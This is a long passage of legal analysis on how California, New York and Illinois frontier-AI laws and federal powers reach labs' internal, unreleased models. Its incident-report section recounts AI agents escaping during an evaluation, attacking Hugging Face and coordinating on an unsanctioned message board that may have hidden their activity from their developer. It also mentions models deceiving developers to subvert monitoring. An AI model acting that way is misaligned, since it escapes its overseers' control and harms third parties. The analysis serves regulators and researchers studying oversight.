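California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that impose duties on companies for their internal use of their frontier models. The legislatures did not have to tie those duties to a sale or to interstate commerce, because a state can rely on its police power.

Lab B therefore can't avoid these laws by arguing that its model is not "used in commerce". But most of their duties don't apply to Lab B, because each law imposes them only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

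### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the only one of the three laws in force. It requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. In the text recorded by AGORA, three of the framework's ten required subjects directly concern unreleased models. The company must describe how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

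SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does, so faster AI research doesn't qualify by itself. The risk can come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a dangerous experiment or poorly secured weights can qualify even if the model is never released.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to keep the promises in its own framework, but it sets no safety standard that a model must meet. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which could give a voluntary commitment legal force. For example, Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a threshold. If a company put a threshold like that into its SB 53 framework and then ignored it, California could sue, though that risk might lead a cautious legal department to promise less.

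Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The word "any" limits the duty to assessments a company has made, and the company's own framework determines how often it makes them and by what method.

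Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law also protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. This protection applies to reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

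Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to notice in the logs that an agent has been probing another company's network might not be covered, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in place.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025. On 27 March 2026, she signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the original law's duties, but the replacement text, published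 by the New York State Senate (2026) as bill S. 8828, has no audit requirement.

The replacement copies most of California's duties on internal use but is stricter in several respects. A company that wants to send its risk summaries less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A company must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company's main owners and its contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. New York did not copy California's whistleblower rules.

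Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. The law combines New York's registration and 72-hour deadline with whistleblower rules like California's. It is the first US law to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

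The auditor will check whether the company has complied with the law, including the parts on internal use, and may see whatever material is reasonably necessary. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. One provision, however, is written as if every model were released. The version of the bill published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the company to keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed", plus five years. Since "deploy" means giving outsiders access, it is unclear how long a company must keep a report about a model it never releases.

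| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
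| Urgent incidents | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Labs and models that fall outside

Lab B has no revenue, so none of the three states requires it to provide a framework or risk summaries, register, or undergo an audit. It must still report critical safety incidents. But the penalty provisions in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers, so if Lab B hid an incident, it would break the law without risking the fine. California's whistleblower rules may be a bigger constraint, because they apply to every frontier developer and employees can enforce them in court.

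When California's Department of Technology makes its yearly recommendations, it must consider whether the definition of a large frontier developer covers "well-resourced" developers. A lab with $2 billion of investors' money is plainly well resourced. But the department can only recommend a change, which the legislature would have to enact.

How these laws treat Lab C depends on what kind of institution it is. A small research institute would fall below the revenue threshold. A private university that takes in more than $500 million a year from tuition, hospitals and grants could count as a large developer in California if it trained a frontier model, even if the model earned nothing. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

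New York's law covers only frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so selling other products there isn't enough. If Lab A trains its strongest model in Texas and only its California staff use it, New York's duties don't apply to that model, even if thousands of New Yorkers pay for the company's chatbot. But if one engineer in Manhattan starts using the internal model every day, New York could argue that it now operates partly in the state.

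SB 53 has no such territorial clause, but it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A secrecy clause in a defence contract might therefore override the duty to tell California about the risks of an internal model.

### Unclear scope, changing systems and unknown models

Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* came out in January 2026, before Illinois acted. It compares SB 53 and the RAISE Act with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in Congress and the European Union's AI Act. Kwon and Casper conclude that all four leave gaps in the oversight of internal use, though the state laws address it more explicitly than the other two.

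#### When internal use begins

Some laws exempt research without saying where research ends, and others define deployment in a way that requires someone outside the company. California's and New York's laws avoid both problems by explicitly covering internal use, but they don't define "extensively". The word could refer to how many employees use a model, how long they have used it, how many of the company's systems it connects to, or how much the company relies on its work. Kwon and Casper consider this the critical ambiguity in both statutes because it leaves unclear when development becomes regulated use.

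The problem is limited to the part of the framework about the decision to start using a model, which is the only part where "extensively" appears. The separate duties to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state summaries of that risk apply to "internal use" without that qualifier. A company could delay its formal review by claiming that only a small team was using the model, but it would have a harder time leaving the model out of its risk summaries.

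Kwon and Casper discuss, but do not advocate, the option of defining covered use by what a system does. A law could apply once an organisation relies on the system for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. Officials would have trouble checking any of this without the company's help. A limit on the total computation used to run the model would be easier to verify but might not reflect the danger. For example, a lab could use a lot of computation to sort harmless documents and very little to run a single agent with permission to edit the next model's training code.

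#### Systems that change between assessments

An internal model can change every day, whereas a company that sells a model has reasons to keep each version stable because customers build products on it. Suppose a lab assesses an internal model in January, then in February trains it further on the company's own code, connects it to new tools and has it direct other models. By March it may be far more capable than the model the lab assessed, and the lab may have split it into several variants that have developed differently.

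Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the company describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require new disclosures. If it judges each change separately, it can call every one minor. Kwon and Casper describe the risk summaries as snapshots of a moving target. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research work led by Claude rose steeply within six months, a period that would contain only two summaries.

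A law could instead require a new assessment when a model shows a specified ability, starts a new kind of high-stakes work or causes a pattern of incidents. Kwon and Casper also consider continuous logs that inspectors could examine. Both approaches would cost companies more, and inspectors would need enough technical skill to understand what they read. Companies might also train models to do well on whatever test triggers a review.

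#### Models that regulators don't know about

A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company, then demands the company's records and checks whether it has complied. With an internal model, the regulator may need those records to establish that the company is covered in the first place. Until something goes wrong, an internal model may also get none of the attention that released models get from users, journalists and outside researchers. Kwon and Casper contrast internal AI with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

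New York's registration rule helps officials find companies but not models. A registered company does not have to report in its disclosure statement how many internal frontier models it has. The new office could perhaps fix this without new legislation, because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements. For example, it could ask each large developer for a list of the frontier models that staff use in New York.

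Officials also have to rely largely on the companies' own descriptions, because the state laws call for summaries of risk assessments while the underlying test results stay with the company. The audits in Illinois should help from 2028, because outside auditors will see more of the evidence. Kwon and Casper describe one possible remedy, in which companies submit evaluation data and methods confidentially. They also discuss fines scaled to revenue, bans on releasing products until a company's internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems.

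Companies have legitimate reasons to resist some of this regulation. Their training methods are valuable, and a government office that holds them becomes another target for thieves. A rule that treats every experiment as internal use could also slow down useful research, including safety research. Kwon and Casper object that legislators may have left internal use lightly regulated by accident, but they don't claim that the strictest rule is best.

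### The first year of incident reports

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and it may not have required a report. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts if the risk has materialised, which most naturally means mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack doesn't seem to fit any of these.

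The remaining ground for a report is deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents' unsanctioned message board might qualify if they used it to hide their activity from OpenAI, but probably not if they used it only to coordinate. The requirement also has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception. The attack began during an evaluation, so that evaluation's purpose would matter too.

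The best-documented escape of the year may therefore have fallen outside the only state reporting duty in force. The New York and Illinois laws define critical safety incidents the same way, so their shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped. The FRONTIER Act's broader triggers would probably have covered the escape.

Incident reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them on to the Governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The law isn't designed to warn victims abroad and doesn't mention foreign governments, so even a prompt report about the Medicare breach might not have reached Australia.

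The public can't yet see how companies have used the incident reporting system, because the reports are confidential. California's yearly summaries of them, with anonymised and aggregated information, are due from 1 January 2027. New York's start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

In the clearest enforcement action so far, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026 for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The alleged wrongdoing happened during development and testing, so California is acting on conduct that precedes release. Allegations like these could support claims under SB 53, which forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and under older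 laws against deceptive business practices. A state's general laws may therefore matter as much for internal use as its AI statutes.

Three days earlier, a private coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private groups can't sue for penalties under any of the three frontier laws, so the coalition needs another legal basis for its claims.

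### The dormant Commerce Clause

A lab challenging one of these laws would probably invoke the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts applying that clause are most hostile to state laws that favour local businesses over out-of-state competitors. The three frontier laws mostly avoid such favouritism, because a large developer has the same duties wherever it is headquartered.

New York's exemption for universities "in New York state" is a possible exception. A Massachusetts university that ran a frontier model partly in New York might owe duties that a New York university doing the same research would not. *Camps Newfound* shows that the dormant Commerce Clause can protect non-profits too. But a court could remove the exemption or extend it to all universities without striking down the law's main duties.

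#### Melons, beer and pork

Even a law that treats everyone alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Courts still use this test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a company to pack its cantaloupes in the state before shipping them. The company already packed them in California, 31 miles away, and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new packing plant. Arizona mainly wanted buyers to know that such good melons came from Arizona. The Court struck down the order.

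In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that required brewers to promise that their prices there were no higher than in neighbouring states. A brewer setting a price in Massachusetts had to consider Connecticut law, and the Court objected partly because the law's practical effect was to control sales in other states. The Court also told judges to consider what would happen if many states passed similar laws. For years, companies cited *Healy* against almost any state law with large effects elsewhere.

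The Court limited that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very tight confinement. California imports nearly all its pork, so the ban mainly affected farms in other states. The pork producers argued that a law with this effect is almost automatically invalid. All nine justices rejected that rule and read *Healy* as a case about price controls that disadvantaged out-of-state trade.

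California won 5–4, but no majority agreed on how courts should weigh a law's burdens against its benefits under *Pike*. Three justices thought judges were not suited to comparing the cost of pork production with the moral value of treating pigs better. Six still supported using *Pike* for laws that don't discriminate. So a lab could still bring a *Pike* challenge, but it would need stronger evidence of harm to interstate trade than the pork producers offered.

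#### A model that never leaves California

Suppose Lab B trains and runs its model in one California building, where all its staff work. California can easily justify regulating the lab, although the same facts make it a difficult case for Congress. The activity happens inside the state, and the people in most immediate danger from an accident may be the neighbours. A reporting duty would hardly burden interstate trade, because the lab does so little of it.

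New York would have a much harder time. Its present law doesn't apply, because the model has no link to the state. If New York stopped requiring that link and told Lab B how to run its model, it would be directly regulating conduct in California by an organisation that did no business in New York. *Ross* would not help much, because the opinion distinguished the pork ban from an Illinois law on company takeovers that had directly regulated transactions outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. New York residents could suffer if the model escaped, but they could also suffer from almost any other dangerous activity in the country.

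Lab A is different because it sells some of its models in New York. The state could copy the structure of the pork ban and prohibit the sale of any model built with an unsafe internal model. Lab A could still do its research however it liked in California, but it would have to meet New York's conditions to sell the resulting model in New York. After *Ross*, a rule like that would have a good chance of surviving, but it wouldn't affect Lab B, which has nothing to sell.

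SB 53 applies to large frontier developers but, unlike New York's law, doesn't say that they or their models need any connection to the state. Read literally, it would require a lab in Texas to send California summaries of what its models do in Texas. California courts presume that state statutes don't govern conduct entirely outside the state unless the legislature clearly says so, and a judge could use that presumption to avoid the constitutional problem. The legislature could add a territorial clause like New York's, but that would exclude some internal models that SB 53 arguably covers now.

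#### The challengers' case and the defence

A challenger would say that AI development is national and that each new state law adds to the burden. A developer might have to prepare frameworks, summaries and incident reports for fifty states, with a different deadline in each. Frazier's argument that a lab can't train a separate model for every state would matter if a state went beyond reporting and changed how labs train. The challenger could also say that a catastrophe would affect the whole country, so a single state gets only a small share of the safety benefit while companies bear the full burden of complying.

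States have a strong defence of the current laws. A lab can use much the same framework in all three states and meet every incident deadline by meeting the shortest. The law firm Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on complying with these laws, expects programmes built for California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois before the audits begin. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, that doesn't look like a "clearly excessive" burden. The company can also still train and use the models it wants under these laws, as long as it follows its own framework.

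A state would face a more serious legal challenge if it capped the share of a lab's research that the lab's models could do. The cap could slow the development of products used in every state, and the lab could calculate its losses. California, for example, would reply that it was regulating work done in California, as it does when it limits pollution from a factory whose goods are sold elsewhere. It would probably win under *Ross*, but it would need to show how the cap made residents safer. The lab might also move its research to another state, leaving California with less control than before.

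### Federal preemption

Congress can pass a statute that overrides, or preempts, otherwise constitutional state laws. It has considered preempting state AI laws several times. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act was narrower. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that "specifically" regulate the development of AI models, but states could still have regulated activities after deployment, including use, and applied general laws.

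Under that distinction, states could have lost their power over automated AI research inside labs while keeping it over chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft to have its greatest effect on laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The draft protected state laws on use after deployment. If deployment means giving outsiders access, a model that stays in the lab is never deployed, so a state might not be able to defend its law by saying that it regulates how a lab uses a finished model. Using a model to design its successor is also part of development.

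Congress has not enacted any of these proposals, and the November revision of the FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place. Each of the three state laws lets developers satisfy some state duties by following federal standards that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter.

To get around the deadlock in Congress, the Trump administration issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The grounds for challenge include that the laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that a federal statute or the Constitution already forbids the law. As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. After *Ross*, a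 suit based mainly on the laws' effects in other states would be hard to win.

A federal statute would be a more serious threat to the state laws, but Congress can preempt only where it has power to legislate. If the Supreme Court narrowed *Raich* and held that Lab B's research was beyond the commerce power, Congress could not use that power to stop California from regulating the research. A company that argues against federal power over its internal models may therefore help protect state laws from preemption.

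## Other US federal powers that do not depend on a sale

If the Supreme Court ever held that the commerce power does not cover a lab like Lab B, Congress could still provide for defence, carry out treaties, tax, spend, and set terms for the use of federal property. None of these powers depends on a sale, but they are less convenient. Some would let officials learn about an unreleased model but not stop a lab from using it, and others apply only to labs that want something from the government.

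### Defence powers and the 2023 reporting rule

Congress can declare war, raise armies and maintain a navy, and it can pass laws that are necessary and proper to do so. The Supreme Court has let it regulate a good deal of civilian life on this basis. In *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), the Court upheld a rent control law that Congress had passed two years after the fighting stopped, reasoning that the war had helped cause the housing shortage. But it warned that the war powers could absorb all of Congress's other powers if Congress used them in peacetime to address every harm that war does to society.

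A rule requiring labs to protect their model weights from foreign spies would fit these powers well, and a rule on containing models that can break into defended networks might too. A rule about what staff may do with customers' private messages would not fit them.

The main statute a president can already use is the Defense Production Act of 1950, best known for letting the government require companies to fill its orders first. Section 705 also lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. These demands must serve the Act's purposes, which include studying whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a year in prison or a $10,000 fine. The Commerce Department has long used section 705 to survey industries such as semiconductors.

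In October 2023, President Biden used the same Act for AI. Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their security measures, say who held the weights, and share the results of their safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly and extending them to training planned for the next six months.

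The reporting requirement came closer than any other federal measure to covering unsold models. It had no revenue test and did not mention a sale, so Lab B would have had to report its training run before the run began. The executive order's duty to report on models applied to "companies", which might have excluded Lab C, but the proposed rule covered organisations generally.

Officials could have asked how labs were using their models, but their questions were mostly about building them. If Lab A had used a finished model to work on designing its successor, the lab would have reported the successor's training run, but not necessarily the model's role in the design.

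The Biden-Harris Administration's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every action due in the order's first year, more than a hundred in all. The quarterly rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as CGTN (2026) recounts. Any president can revoke an executive order, and a later president could reissue this one without asking Congress, provided that section 705, which Congress has to renew every few years, was still in force.

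The new order might face a lawsuit. Critics of the 2023 order argued that Congress wrote the Act to deal with production and shortages, and that permanent monitoring of a civilian industry went beyond it. That argument is stronger since 2024, when courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Even a valid reporting rule would only require labs to report, so the government would need another statute to make a lab suspend an internal model.

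### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for an export even when nothing is sold. For example, a lab that copies its model weights from California to its own office in London has exported them. The Act rests on Congress's power over foreign commerce as well as its defence powers, so a ruling that narrowed *Raich* would probably not affect it.

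#### Foreign staff

A lab can also export technology without sending it abroad. Under Commerce Department regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States counts as an export to that employee's home country, called a "deemed export". The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, and the department can exempt particular technologies, as it has for some technology related to advanced chips.

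If the department controlled frontier model weights and kept the deemed export rule in force, Lab B would need a licence before an engineer on a work visa could inspect the weights, depending on the engineer's nationality. The same engineer could probably still give the model tasks, because users see a model's answers and not its weights. The control would therefore limit who could steal or copy the model much more than what the lab could do with it. If all of Lab B's staff were American, the control would have no effect inside the lab.

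#### The 2025 control on unpublished weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule excluded models whose weights anyone could download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

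Unlike most AI laws, this control applied only until the developer published the weights. Export rules work this way because a licence requirement can't keep information from anyone once it is public. They also exempt "fundamental research", meaning research that its authors intend to publish and have not agreed to keep secret. Lab C could often rely on that exemption if it worked like an ordinary university laboratory, but Lab B could not, because it plans to publish nothing.

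The rule would have helped against theft and careless transfers, but it did not address automated AI research within the United States, because a lab that trains and runs its model domestically exports nothing.

#### The November 2026 rule on remote use

Companies can use a chip they don't possess by renting time on it over the internet. A Commerce Department rule on this practice took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

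Whether a licence is needed depends on who uses the computing power, so the rule can affect a Chinese lab even if nobody outside the lab ever sees its model. It doesn't cover an American lab that uses its own chips in an American data centre. The chip bills that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now supports have a similar limit. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, and Amodei presents them as ways to hold back China.

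### Treaties

The president can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree, and Congress can then pass laws to carry it out, even on subjects it might not otherwise be able to regulate. The leading case is *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Congress had passed a law to protect migratory birds in 1913, but two federal trial courts held that it had no power to do so. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law in 1918. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new law. The Supreme Court upheld it because the treaty was valid and the law was a necessary and proper way to carry it out.

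A treaty limiting automated AI research could likewise support a rule on internal models. If the United States and China each promised to stop their labs from letting models build their own successors unsupervised, Congress could impose that limit on Lab B without having to show a link to commerce.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) makes this less certain. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her best friend, who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the friend burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices sided with Bond. Six read the law narrowly because they would not assume that Congress meant to reach an ordinary local assault unless it said so clearly. The other three thought the law was unconstitutional as applied to Bond, and two of them, Justices Scalia and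 Thomas, rejected the reasoning in *Holland* outright.

Congress could address the majority's concern by stating in the statute that it covers internal use. The attack on *Holland* is a longer-term risk, although an AI treaty between major powers would be much closer to traditional diplomacy than Bond's act of putting chemicals on a doorknob was.

The bigger obstacle is that no such treaty exists. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline with China, but a hotline would not oblige either country to restrict its labs. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level probably requires international coordination. Lifland thinks a safe slowdown would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China.

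### Taxes, grants and contracts

Congress may tax activities that it might not be able to regulate directly, as the health insurance ruling in *NFIB* showed. Federal law already taxes people who make certain weapons, such as grenades, even if they never sell them, and requires them to register the weapon and get approval before making it.

A tax on training could follow that model. At a rate of one dollar for every 10^20 operations, a lab would owe $1 million on a training run of 10^26 operations. That is a small sum for a frontier lab, and the tax would be useful mainly because the lab would have to file a return reporting the size, date and place of each run. Lab B would have to file one even though it has no revenue. Congress could also tax the computation a lab uses to *run* internal models, which would give officials a rough measure of how much work those models do.

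A tax would not stop a developer that is willing and able to pay it. If Congress set the rate so high that nobody could afford to train, courts might treat it as a penalty rather than a tax, as the Supreme Court did in 1922 with a tax on employers of child labour. Any safety rules attached to the tax would also have to help collect it. The Court's decision in the home distilling case now before it should clarify how closely such rules must be tied to collection.

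Under its spending power, the government can offer money on condition that the recipient follows certain rules, as long as the conditions are clear and related to the purpose of the money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, does this for genetic engineering. An institution that takes NIH money for such research must follow the agency's safety guidelines in all its research of that kind, including privately funded projects. A similar condition on federal AI grants would probably cover Lab C's internal model. Lab B takes no grants, so it would not be affected.

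Lab A is more exposed as a government supplier. Agencies could refuse to buy its products unless it disclosed its unreleased models or let inspectors see how it secured them. The Defense Department already makes contractors protect sensitive military information on their own computers. If a president imposed such conditions on internal models without Congress, courts would probably ask how they related to economical and efficient purchasing. Several courts blocked a vaccine requirement for contractors' staff in 2021 and 2022 after asking how it related to that goal.

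The government could also set conditions when it leases land to AI labs. In an executive order reproduced by CustomsMobile, it promised to make federal land available for large data centres (those that need more than 100 megawatts). A lease could require the lab to log what its internal agents do there, though a lab that disliked the terms could build on private land instead.

### Rules for chip sellers and data centres

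The equipment used to train a frontier model is harder to hide than the model itself. Training takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make, and a great deal of electricity. For this reason, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls computing power the most promising lever for regulators. Rules on suppliers still rest mostly on the commerce power, but they can apply to the sale of chips or computing time even when the model is never sold.

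The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced that December, is a useful example even though it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. It would have required owners of the largest data centres to report each one's location and owner to a new office in the Commerce Department. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Real runs are well below the theoretical maximum speed, so a month might be more realistic.

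Lab B would have had to report its data centre if it owned one, and its landlord would have had to report it if Lab B rented. Neither report would have covered the model, but the new office would at least have known where to start asking. That would have helped with a basic problem in the current state laws, that regulators may not know an internal model exists.

The bill also required chip sellers and cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report suspicious ones. This requirement would not have applied to Lab B, an American company. The Commerce Department had proposed a similar rule for cloud providers in January 2024, also limited to foreign customers.

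The bill's rules on models were less useful for models used internally. It defined a covered model as one "accessible to users in the United States", which leaves open whether a lab's own staff count as users. Its strongest power, a ban on deploying a dangerous model, applied only when a developer gave access to the model outside its custody. Developers would have had to secure their weights and test models during training, but the tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

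Just Security's proposal would let governments license training runs above a set size, which would cover an unreleased model from the start. But it most strongly recommends a power to pause deployment, and treats it as an advantage that regulators could not interfere in training, testing and refining. Under that power, Lab A could keep using a paused model to build the next one.

Congress could instead cap the computing power that a lab spends on AI research. Lifland prefers this to Amodei's suggestion of blocking models once they reach a dangerous level of capability. A cap would apply equally to Lab A and Lab B, and data centre records would help officials check compliance. Officials would still have to distinguish computing used for research from computing that serves customers, which often runs on the same chips.

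### The Atomic Energy Act as a precedent

Congress has previously regulated a dangerous technology without making the rules depend on a sale. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all material that could fuel a bomb. The 1954 Act let private companies into the industry, but only with a licence. Nobody may make, possess or use a nuclear reactor without one, even if they never sell any electricity. A similar rule covers plutonium and enriched uranium.

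The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 refers to commerce when it covers transferring or receiving a reactor, but not when it covers making, possessing or using one. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, includes a commerce phrase in its definition of a model. For making, possessing and using a reactor, the link to commerce appears in the 1954 Act's findings, alongside the common defence and public health. If a court rejected one of these grounds, the government could still argue the others.

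An AI statute on this pattern might make it unlawful to train, possess or use a model above 10^26 operations without a licence. Lab A would need a licence before its internal model wrote any code. Lab B would need one even though it has no revenue. Lab C would also need one, but possibly one with lighter requirements. Universities already run small research reactors under federal licences, and Congress told the regulator to regulate them only as much as safety and security require.

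A licence also allows continuing supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors can walk into a power plant's control room, read the logs and watch the staff work, so they don't depend on quarterly summaries. An inspector with the same access to an AI lab might notice that the lab had given an agent permission to edit its successor's training code.

The comparison between AI and nuclear technology has weak points. Plutonium is scarce, detectable and hard to make, whereas someone can copy a model's weights in hours and carry them on a few drives. Reactor hazards are understood well enough for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write detailed standards for pumps and valves, but nobody could yet write an equally detailed standard for keeping control of a model that does research. The number of computing operations is also a much cruder guide to danger than uranium enrichment.

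Congress also kept reactor safety almost entirely for the federal government, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1983 that states can't regulate it. If an AI statute copied that feature, it could displace the state laws that now cover internal use.

### Limits on compelled reports and inspections

The Bill of Rights applies whichever power Congress uses. Even a treaty can't override it.

#### Reports and free speech

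The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including by requiring a lab to write a report. Courts tend to accept requirements to give a regulator factual reports in confidence. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's challenge to a duty to disclose its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Much economic regulation would be unworkable if companies could refuse to give officials such information.

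Requiring companies to report publicly on contested subjects is legally riskier. California required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, and the state published the answers. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional because it made companies state opinions on controversial matters.

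A federal law would therefore be safest from legal challenge if it required labs to report facts, such as how much computation a run used, which staff can reach the weights, and what an agent did during an incident. A lab would have a stronger objection to having to publish its view of whether its models might one day escape human control. Risk assessments fall between the two because they mix test results with judgement. Keeping them confidential helps the government in court but prevents outside researchers from checking them.

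A ban on publishing information would face much stronger objections. The Atomic Energy Act treats data about nuclear weapon design as restricted no matter who produced it. In 1979, a federal judge used the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

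#### Inspections and resident evaluators

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Inspectors normally need the owner's consent or a warrant, though a warrant for a routine inspection doesn't require evidence of wrongdoing. "Closely regulated" industries are an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police checked a junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the state had a substantial interest in stopping car theft, surprise checks were necessary, and the statute limited when, where and what officers could inspect.

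The Court has kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down, 5–4, a city ordinance under which hotel owners could be jailed for refusing to show their guest registers to a police officer who asked. The ordinance gave owners no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before they complied. The Court said it had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards.

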